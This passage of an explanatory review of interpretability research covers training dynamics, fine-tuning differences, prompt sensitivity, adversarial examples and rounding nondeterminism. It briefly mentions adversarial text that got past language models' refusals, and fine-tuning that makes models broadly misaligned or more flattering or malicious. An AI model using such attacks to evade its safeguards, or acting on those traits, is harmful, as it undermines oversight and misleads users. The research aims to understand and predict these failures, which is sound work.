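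He and colleagues then trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Faster learning in this matrix made the models express sooner what a probe could already read. Early in training, the fastest version had a loss 1.2 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) below the normal one, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. An early difference between two models may therefore reflect how quickly they learned to express information rather than which of them had it. The experiment tested only one small setting, in which the unembedding matrix holds about 42% of the parameters, compared with 10% in the billion-parameter Pythia.

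Researchers can also test which features are enough to preserve the model's output at each checkpoint. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) decomposed an activation, removed some of the parts, and put the rest back into the model. Across seven models, they could preserve the output with much less of the decomposition than they needed to reconstruct the activation. A new feature may therefore appear in a reconstruction without the model having begun to rely on it.

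### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient tracks training without a dictionary of features. It describes how much freedom the weights have to change before the loss gets worse. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines it using the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained weights. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

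V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value in the neighbourhood, the area is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights' possible variation makes no difference, so the model is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests. For a real network, researchers estimate λ by making random changes to the weights while staying in a region of low loss.

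Hoogland and colleagues followed the coefficient through the training of a small language model and found five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, which can have gaps. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. One weakness of the method is that it can detect a change without identifying it, and the researchers couldn't determine the main change in the fifth stage.

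Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient separately for each attention head's weights in a two-layer model with no MLPs. Heads with similar functions had similar curves during training, and the curves led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit for memorised token sequences. They didn't have to specify the type of head in advance, as researchers do when searching for induction heads. But the estimates take a lot of computing power, and Barez and colleagues say that this per-head version has worked only in toy models.

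### What checkpoints leave out

Very few large models have public checkpoints from throughout their training, so much of this work uses Pythia, which has 154. Training a crosscoder takes more compute as it includes more checkpoints, and the choice of checkpoints can also change the result. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix of the billion-parameter Pythia model and classed 24% of the crosscoder's features as appearing early and then fading. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

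Findings from Pythia may also depend on how its developers trained it. Its learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, close to when many features form. In the small models, halving this warm-up period did not shift the timing of changes in the unembedding matrix, which is some evidence that the warm-up is not the cause. In OLMo-2-7B, the unembedding matrix seemed to change most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training phase, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

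An explanation of a model at one checkpoint may be wrong about the next, even if the model's accuracy is identical, because the mechanism behind a behavior can change during training. Barez and colleagues cite work in which an algorithm persisted through training while the components implementing it changed, and other work in which induction heads turned into heads that represent the task shown by a few examples. In the smaller Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that three different features were the main contributor to subject-verb agreement at different points in training, in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are".

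Knowing when a feature appeared also doesn't explain why it did. To learn why, researchers have to change something about training, as Olsson and colleagues did by altering attention. Chan and colleagues instead varied the data in small experiments, and found that transformers learned to use examples in the prompt only when the training data had many rare classes and items of the same class tended to occur close together. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention patterns that match grammatical relations in a masked language model, which fills in missing words, the grammatical ability that normally follows those patterns appeared later.

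### What fine-tuning changes

Crosscoders can also compare a base model, which only continues text, with the chat model developers make by training it further. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that had a direction in the chat model but almost none in the base model. Most of these features were in fact present in the base model too, although the crosscoder's results make them look like concepts learned during fine-tuning.

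The sparsity penalty causes this error in two ways. First, it can remove a feature from a model where the feature is weak. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. Dropping it from the base model adds a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. Keeping it adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sparsity weight, or 0.02 if that weight is 0.2. The crosscoder therefore drops it from the base model, and the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

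The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature. If a feature has a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. When the split occurs, one concept seems to disappear and another to appear, although nothing has changed.

Minder and colleagues tested each supposedly new feature by measuring how well it could explain the base model's activations when rescaled to fit them. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, which fixes the average number of active features and does not penalize length, so a split feature uses up two places instead of one. Most of the features this version assigned only to the chat model passed the test. Some detect harmful requests, and others detect false statements by the user or questions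 about the model's own feelings.

They also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured, the half of the features that the new crosscoder ranked as most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. All the features together closed 78% of the gap over those tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the unexplained part of the activations mattered at least as much as the features. About 40% of the chat features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

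Even the improved method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Earlier work suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has, but this comparison can't show whether that is true. The problem with the faulty penalty also affects studies of pretraining. The crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* use a penalty of the same form, and a feature whose direction has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint will also have no measured effect there. Some features that seem specific to one stage may therefore be artefacts. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty and argue that splitting a shared feature would waste space in the dictionary, though they observed such splitting among some very active features.

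### Is sudden emergence real?

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, but its scores on some tasks stay near zero and then jump, either during training or from one model size to the next. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric produces these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.5, its score is 0.1%. At 0.8 the score is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

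This explains some reported cases, but Barez and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. The total loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly, if it learns them at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues found evidence of this by grouping examples whose losses changed in similar ways, which revealed abruptly learned concepts that were not visible in the overall loss curve.

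Gradual changes inside a network can also produce sudden changes in its behaviour. In modular addition, the circuit grows gradually while accuracy on new examples jumps. Singh and colleagues found in controlled settings that many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads, and that their combined effect produced a sharp transition. Ge and colleagues observed both gradual and abrupt features in the same model. Sudden emergence therefore seems real for some quantities and an artefact for others, and we can't tell which from a jump in a benchmark score alone.

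### Same output, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that how networks produce an output matters, even when they always produce the same one. It uses networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Since the pixels are the only inputs, the researchers could also draw every neuron's activation as a picture.

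One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from small random variations. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, until it drew the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the second network, the symmetry appeared only in the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull wink or open its mouth, but in the second network it only distorted the picture.

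Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the copy stores what should be one concept in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce this in large models too. If so, a counting circuit that researchers find on one set of prompts might not be the one the model uses on another.

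The researchers found the same disorder when they analyzed the copy along directions other than its individual neurons, which is evidence against the objection that the representation is tidy and the neurons are just an awkward way to look at it. Networks with a more standard activation function were disordered too. A more serious problem is that the two networks differ in much more than the training algorithm. People selected the Picbreeder images over many generations, the network grew from a simpler one, and nobody was aiming for a skull at the start. Training a network to draw only one skull also puts little pressure on it to learn what skulls have in common, whereas a language model has to reuse what it learns across a huge range of texts.

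The evidence for language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that a larger model might have learned one general method or might have covered more cases, and that it is impossible to tell which from its answers. They also cite research on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which tracked the board using many narrow rules instead of the general rules of the game. However, BLOOM came to share agreement features across languages, which suggests that further training can bring separate representations together, at least for related languages. The hypothesis is plausible for some abilities, but the skull is weak evidence about how common the problem is in large models.

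### Tracing behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples that led a model to behave as it does. The simplest approach is to search for copied text. OLMoTrace, for example, finds the longest passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in trillions of tokens of training data. This works well for memorised facts, but a translation or an original poem may depend heavily on texts it shares no phrases with.

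Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Let g be the gradient of the loss on that example, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and let t be the gradient of the loss on the output under study. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The influence is

influence = −tᵀH⁻¹g

The term −H⁻¹g is the estimated shift in the model's weights, and multiplying it by t gives the resulting change in the loss on the output. A negative value means the example made the output more likely. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that H has an inverse, which is rarely true of a large network. H also has one entry for every pair of weights, so researchers change the objective slightly and approximate the matrix layer by layer.

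Another method, TracIn, estimates a training example's influence from saved checkpoints and doesn't need an inverse Hessian. One training step on an example changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on that example. If t is the gradient of the loss on the output, the step changes that loss by about −η(t·g). For example, if η is 0.01 and t·g is 3, the loss falls by about 0.03. TracIn adds up η(t·g) over the checkpoints, and the individual terms show when in training the example mattered most. The sum is a rough estimate because the gradients may change a lot between checkpoints.

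Barez and colleagues list further problems, including variation between training runs and the resources needed to apply these methods to the largest models. The most convincing test is to train again on different data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered datasets and found that the models did not acquire the dangerous biological knowledge that the filters targeted. However, Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. Recent methods also try to estimate which training examples affected a concept that an SAE feature represents.

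### Has anyone predicted a behaviour in advance?

No one has yet shown that an internal measure can predict a new ability before it emerges in the pretraining of a large model. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, meaning that researchers study a finished mechanism and then look for signs of it in older checkpoints. For example, Nanda and colleagues had to understand the complete algorithm for modular addition before they could define their progress measures. The local learning coefficient doesn't require understanding the mechanism first, but so far researchers have matched its changes to events they already knew about.

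Internal signals have been better at predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found persona features whose activity predicts whether a fine-tuned model will become broadly misaligned, meaning that training on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Using directions for traits such as flattery or malice, Chen and colleagues could flag datasets and individual examples that would strengthen the trait before any fine-tuning took place. Both methods require someone to choose or discover the relevant trait first, so they may miss behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

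Other forecasts rely only on behaviour. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared with more fine-tuning data. From this they could predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Jones and colleagues used the highest probabilities of harmful responses in a small sample of prompts to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many prompts. Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast which training passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid missing passages that will be memorised, because a false alarm wastes only a small trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage.

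## Why can a small change to the input change what a model does?

A model's behaviour can change without any further training, simply because someone misspells a word in a prompt or puts quotation marks around it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much such changes matter. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should leave the right answer the same, then compared each model's accuracy before and after. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

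| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Quotation marks around the prompt | Paraphrase with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −9.4 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

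Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models in 2025, each lost several points to typos and stray spaces. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Paraphrases lowered the other models' scores only slightly. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy wording may have made some questions easier, so rewordings by people could lower scores more.

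Some of these changes aren't small. The typo setting alters each word with 50% probability. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing words or broken spacing and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer, but a person would also find many of the altered questions harder to read. Other drops in score have little to do with understanding. With quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option question, so it probably often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program required. On a programming benchmark, scores collapsed when words were broken up, because the models copied the stray spaces into their code and the code no longer ran.

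Average accuracy also hides some of the instability, since a rewording can fix one answer while spoiling another. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of its versions. The averages for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, or 0.125 on average, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the wording. This share was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and might have changed its answer on a second run with the same wording. A high share doesn't mean that errors are common.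 If a model failed on 1% of the versions of every question, its share would be 100%.

Changes of this size can affect comparisons between models. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but barely made it more stable. Its average loss from the most damaging word-level changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

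Rewording is one of several small changes that can alter an output. An attacker can search for the change that does the most damage within some limit, and that change may be one nobody would make by accident. A model can even give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on how a server organises the calculation. An explanation of one of these effects may not apply to the others.

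### Interference as an opening for attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, someone changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier mistakes a truck for a car. The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back within the allowed limit, and repeats.

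Superposition may be one reason small, deliberate changes to an input can have a large effect on a model. Suppose the directions of 100 other features each overlap by 0.05 with a network's "wheel" direction. If an attacker nudges one of those features by 0.1, the wheel reading changes by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is too little to matter. If the attacker nudges all 100 so that they push the reading the same way, it changes by 0.5. With random signs, most of the nudges cancel out, and the typical change is √100 × 0.005, or about 0.05. A network that ignores readings below 0.3 would filter out the random noise but still respond to the attack. The gap widens with more features: with 400, the aligned change is 2 and the random one is about 0.1.

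Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on small networks in which they could control the amount of superposition. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to squeeze the input x through a layer h with fewer dimensions than there were classes:

h = Wx, score of class c = w_c·h

To make the target class t overtake the source class s, an attacker has to find an input change δ that increases (w_t − w_s)·Wδ. For a change of fixed length, the best choice is

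δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacker changes each part of the input in proportion to how far its direction in the hidden layer points from the source class towards the target class. When class directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes, which wouldn't matter if all the directions were perpendicular.

The attacks found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity with the predicted direction of 0.97 when the network had 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about 0. The match would have been close with or without superposition, because in a network this simple the predicted direction is also the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and the attack follows gradients.

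Experiments that remove superposition provide better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered which class actually had the most evidence. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the networks steadily easier to attack.

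The same geometry could explain why attacks often transfer, so that an input crafted to fool one model also fools another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks should therefore share weaknesses if training gives them the same pattern of overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues varied how consistently networks learned the same pattern by changing which classes tended to occur together in the data. When classes occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, with neighbours often occurring together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

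In image classifiers, the result depends on how tightly the researchers compressed the final layer. They trained vision transformers to sort images into ten classes and measured whether each attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes in the pattern that the overlaps predict. With two dimensions before the output, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on normal images had fallen to 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Attacks still succeeded on that model, so something else must have been responsible for much of its weakness. Strong weight decay had an effect similar to compression, reducing the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

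Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say superposition may be the main cause of this sensitivity. They trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were easier to attack. They then trained new networks partly on adversarial examples, which made them more robust. These networks stored fewer features, and the average overlap between features was about half that in ordinary networks.

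In the toy networks, superposition and robustness affect each other. But vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, and networks trained for robustness were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

For a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the model robust changes its superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition in such a model. They measured superposition indirectly, by training SAEs on the activations. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features, which would make sense if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but another possibility is that a network trained to ignore fine detail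 has less varied activations, which would be easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between its features. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once.

All of this evidence comes from toy networks and image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, and replacing one token changes the embedding at that position by a large amount. Language models can still be attacked. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zou and colleagues in which adversarial text got past the models' refusals more than 80% of the time. But no experiment described here shows that such text works because of interference between features.

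### Patterns in the data

An older explanation attributes this sensitivity to the training data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. For example, a fine texture that people don't notice might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Training a classifier only for accuracy favors the use of such features. An attacker can then add the cat texture to a picture that still looks like a dog to try to change the classifier's prediction.

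In one experiment, researchers slightly altered images, such as pictures of dogs, so that an existing classifier classified them as something else, such as cats, and then gave them that wrong label. A new classifier trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real cats, not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

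Gorton and Lewis interpret this result differently. They think the alteration activates a mixture of useful features that overlap with "cat" in the first network, and that a new network can learn something true about cats from that mixture. This is plausible if the two networks have similar overlaps, but Gorton and Lewis did not rerun the experiment to check. Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. They argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that represents it at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and fragile in one where it overlaps with those directions.

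The two accounts describe different causes and conflict only if someone claims that one explains everything. Both attribute transfer to the data that models have in common. If superposition were the only cause, a wide enough network would resist attacks, but a network of any width could still rely on faint textures. The toy experiments can't settle this, because every part of their input is genuine evidence for some class. Their networks had no faint, misleading patterns to learn, so it isn't surprising that removing superposition removed the whole problem. A proper test would change the amount of superposition in a real classifier while keeping the data the same, which researchers can't yet do.

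### What happens inside a model when someone rewords a prompt

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) is the most direct study of ordinary rewording in language models. It compares pairs of prompts that ask the same multiple-choice question in different words, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". The eleven models it tested were small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters.

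Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations of the two prompts at some layer, and let g be the gradient of the right answer's log probability with respect to the activation at h₀. If the two activations are close together, then

change in log probability ≈ g·(h₁ − h₀)

A dot product can never be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives an approximate upper bound:

|change in log probability| ≤ |g| × |h₁ − h₀|

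In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two activations grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across these layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, ResNet-101, which mostly brings images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push rewordings apart.

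The actual change can be much smaller than the upper bound, however. Suppose the gradient has a length of 2 and the activations are 10 apart, so the bound is 20. If the difference between the activations is at right angles to the gradient, the log probability doesn't change. If the difference points in a random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the typical change is only about 0.4. The activations for two rewordings could be far apart in directions that record style and have no effect on the answer.

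The rise across layers is even weaker evidence. For a given pair of prompts, the bounds at all layers apply to the same change in log probability. If the approximation holds, a low bound in an early layer limits that change however high the later bounds are. The approximation may not hold in the later layers, since it assumes that the activations are close together.

The distances in the language model also can't be compared directly with those in the image classifier. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's activations to length one before measuring distances, but they didn't do this for the language model, where distances reach 70. Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart. Activations in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, so two of them can move farther apart even if the angle between them stays the same or shrinks.

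Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which takes every pair of wordings for a question and counts how often one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. But each trend line rests on only two or three models. Typos moved the activations farthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This result fits better with other evidence, since Romanou and colleagues also found paraphrases to be mild and typos harmful for most models. Misspelling a word often breaks it into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens intact.

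Liu and Chu also ran a causal test. They call it steering, but it is activation patching, from the second wording into the first at a chosen layer. They then measured how far the resulting log probability was from the one that the second wording normally gives. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average gaps were:

- 2.49 without patching, which means that one wording typically made the right answer about 12 times as probable as the other did
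- 1.66 with a patch a quarter of the way through the model
- 1.06 with a patch halfway through
- 0.73 with a patch three quarters of the way through

The gap shrank in all eleven models, and later patches shrank it more. This shows that the difference between the activations carries much of the effect of the wording, which the correlations could not show, but it doesn't show that distance matters. Replacing everything the later layers use would make the output match the second wording exactly, however far apart the two activations had been. The remaining gap presumably comes from other token positions, which still hold activations from the first wording that later attention layers can read. A stronger test would shrink the distance in directions that don't affect the answer and check whether the model stayed just as sensitive.

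### Different answers to identical prompts

Even an identical prompt can produce different answers. This is normal when a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can also give different answers under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token.

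The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Models usually run in a number format called BF16, which stores so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a computer has to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

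A server changes this order because it processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says this is the main reason for the variation, since the number of users changes all the time. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (msuiche) reports that in one of the lab's tests, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens.

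Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences by running four models with greedy decoding under twelve conditions, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the mathematics contest AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the conditions, or about three of the contest's 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. The length of the model's answers to the same AIME question had a typical standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a number format with many more digits, the standard deviation of its AIME'24 accuracy was zero.

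Rounding errors can grow as they pass through the layers. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derives a bound on the total. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

relative error of the final activation ≤ u × Σ M(ℓ) × (1 + ρ(ℓ+1)) × … × (1 + ρ(L))

where u is the relative size of one rounding error, M(ℓ) measures how much rounding layer ℓ adds, and each ρ measures how strongly a later layer can respond to a change in its input. If a model has 12 layers and every ρ is 0.5, an error in the first layer could be 1.5¹¹, or about 86, times as large by the end. Like the bound for rewordings, this is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. In GPT-2, an estimate based on the formula rose and fell with the actual error in all 18 runs, but it was only moderately good at identifying which layers were responsible (a rank correlation of 0.36).

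Islam and colleagues added tiny changes to the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B and found that the effect depended on the size of the change. Below a certain size, the change disappeared in rounding and the final activation stayed exactly the same. Somewhat larger changes occasionally made the activation jump suddenly, and the jump could be a million times as large as the change. Once the changes were large enough to outweigh the rounding, the activation responded more smoothly.

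A tiny change can still be small after it is multiplied by a million. For ordinary prompts, the jumps moved the final activation by less than 0.02, while the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens stayed above 0.5. The choice of token became erratic only when the researchers constructed an input on which two tokens were almost tied. In a fine grid of points around that input, neighbouring points produced different top tokens roughly 16% of the time. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems where several AI agents work together, but they didn't test any such system.

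Errors can grow from token to token as well as from layer to layer. Greedy decoding usually prevents this at first, because a difference too small to change the chosen token leaves the text the same. Once a rounding difference changes a single token, the two runs continue from different texts. This is more likely to happen in long answers. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 5% of 500-token answers would diverge somewhere, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. This helps explain why the reasoning models in the tests by Yuan and colleagues varied more than the others.

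Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this protection by giving the model a weighted average of all possible next tokens as its next input, so small differences carried over from step to step. Some of the resulting feedback loops settled into repeating text, and others behaved chaotically. Changing only how the computer grouped the requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The results show that the same rounding error can grow or die out depending on what the model is doing, but the numbers don't apply directly to ordinary text generation, which works differently.

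Developers can remove this source of variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows a model by about 34% on average. The fixed order makes an answer repeatable but no less sensitive to wording, since a prompt with one extra space would still go through a different calculation.

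### Thin margins

Whether a shift inside the model changes its answer depends on the decision margin, the gap between its scores for the chosen answer and the runner-up. Suppose a shift lowers this gap by 0.2. If the scores were 8 and 4, the probability of the first answer, considering only these two, falls from 98.2% to 97.8%. If they were 8 and 7.9, the same reduction lowers it from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the model gives the other answer.

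Yuan and colleagues report two runs in which a model produced different text from the same prompt. In one run, the most probable next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one score could have closed the gap.

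A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers can therefore make a small internal change look large. But thin margins can't explain all of the losses in *Brittlebench*. When two answers are almost tied, a random shift should correct a wrong answer about as often as it spoils a right one, so average accuracy should barely change. This was roughly true of most of the paraphrases. Typos and broken spacing lowered accuracy in every model, which suggests that they also make it harder for a model to recover the question's meaning. The margin measures only how large a shift an answer can withstand, so predicting which rewordings will cause errors would also require knowing how far, and in which direction, each one moves the scores.

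## Can interpretability tools predict or explain sensitivity to small input changes?

Measurements inside a model might predict which rewordings will cause errors, if those errors depend on how far a rewording moves the model's scores. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) on two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They used 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and six altered versions of each, some with rearranged grammar and others with an added distraction. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but got 193 (8%) of the 2,394 altered versions of those questions wrong.

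### Predicting which rewordings cause errors

The predictor combines three numbers:

- The decision margin on the original question.
- The displacement, which is the distance between the activations of the original and altered versions at the last token. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers measured it after layer 52 of 64.
- The growth of the displacement, which is the distance after layer 54 divided by the distance after layer 52.

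A small margin, a large displacement and fast growth all raise the predicted risk. Hu and colleagues fitted the weights on five of the six kinds of alteration and tested them on the sixth, using questions they had left out of the fitting.

They evaluated the risk scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. For example, two failures and three successes form six failure-success pairs. If the failure has the higher score in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

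The three numbers together reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B. The margin alone reached 0.869 and 0.787, so much of the risk depends on how close the original decision was. Comparing versions of the same question, which all share the same original margin, shows that the internal measurements also help predict failures. Qwen3-32B failed on some versions and succeeded on others for 92 questions. Across all pairs of a failed and a successful version of the same question, the failed version had the larger displacement in 68% and the faster growth in 78%. A sum of the two measures was higher for the failed version in 81% of pairs.

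Hu and colleagues had first tried a simpler method, predicting the new margin with the kind of gradient estimate behind Liu and Chu's bound. They expected the model to fail when the estimate fell below zero. Using activations from halfway through the model, this first-order estimate scored only 0.683, well below the score for the margin alone, and it almost never predicted that the margin would fall below zero. A rewording apparently moves the activation too far for a gradient estimate to stay accurate when many layers remain. Gradient estimates worked much better close to the output. On a different set of questions, adding an estimate from layer 54 to the three numbers raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though the set contained only 14 failures.

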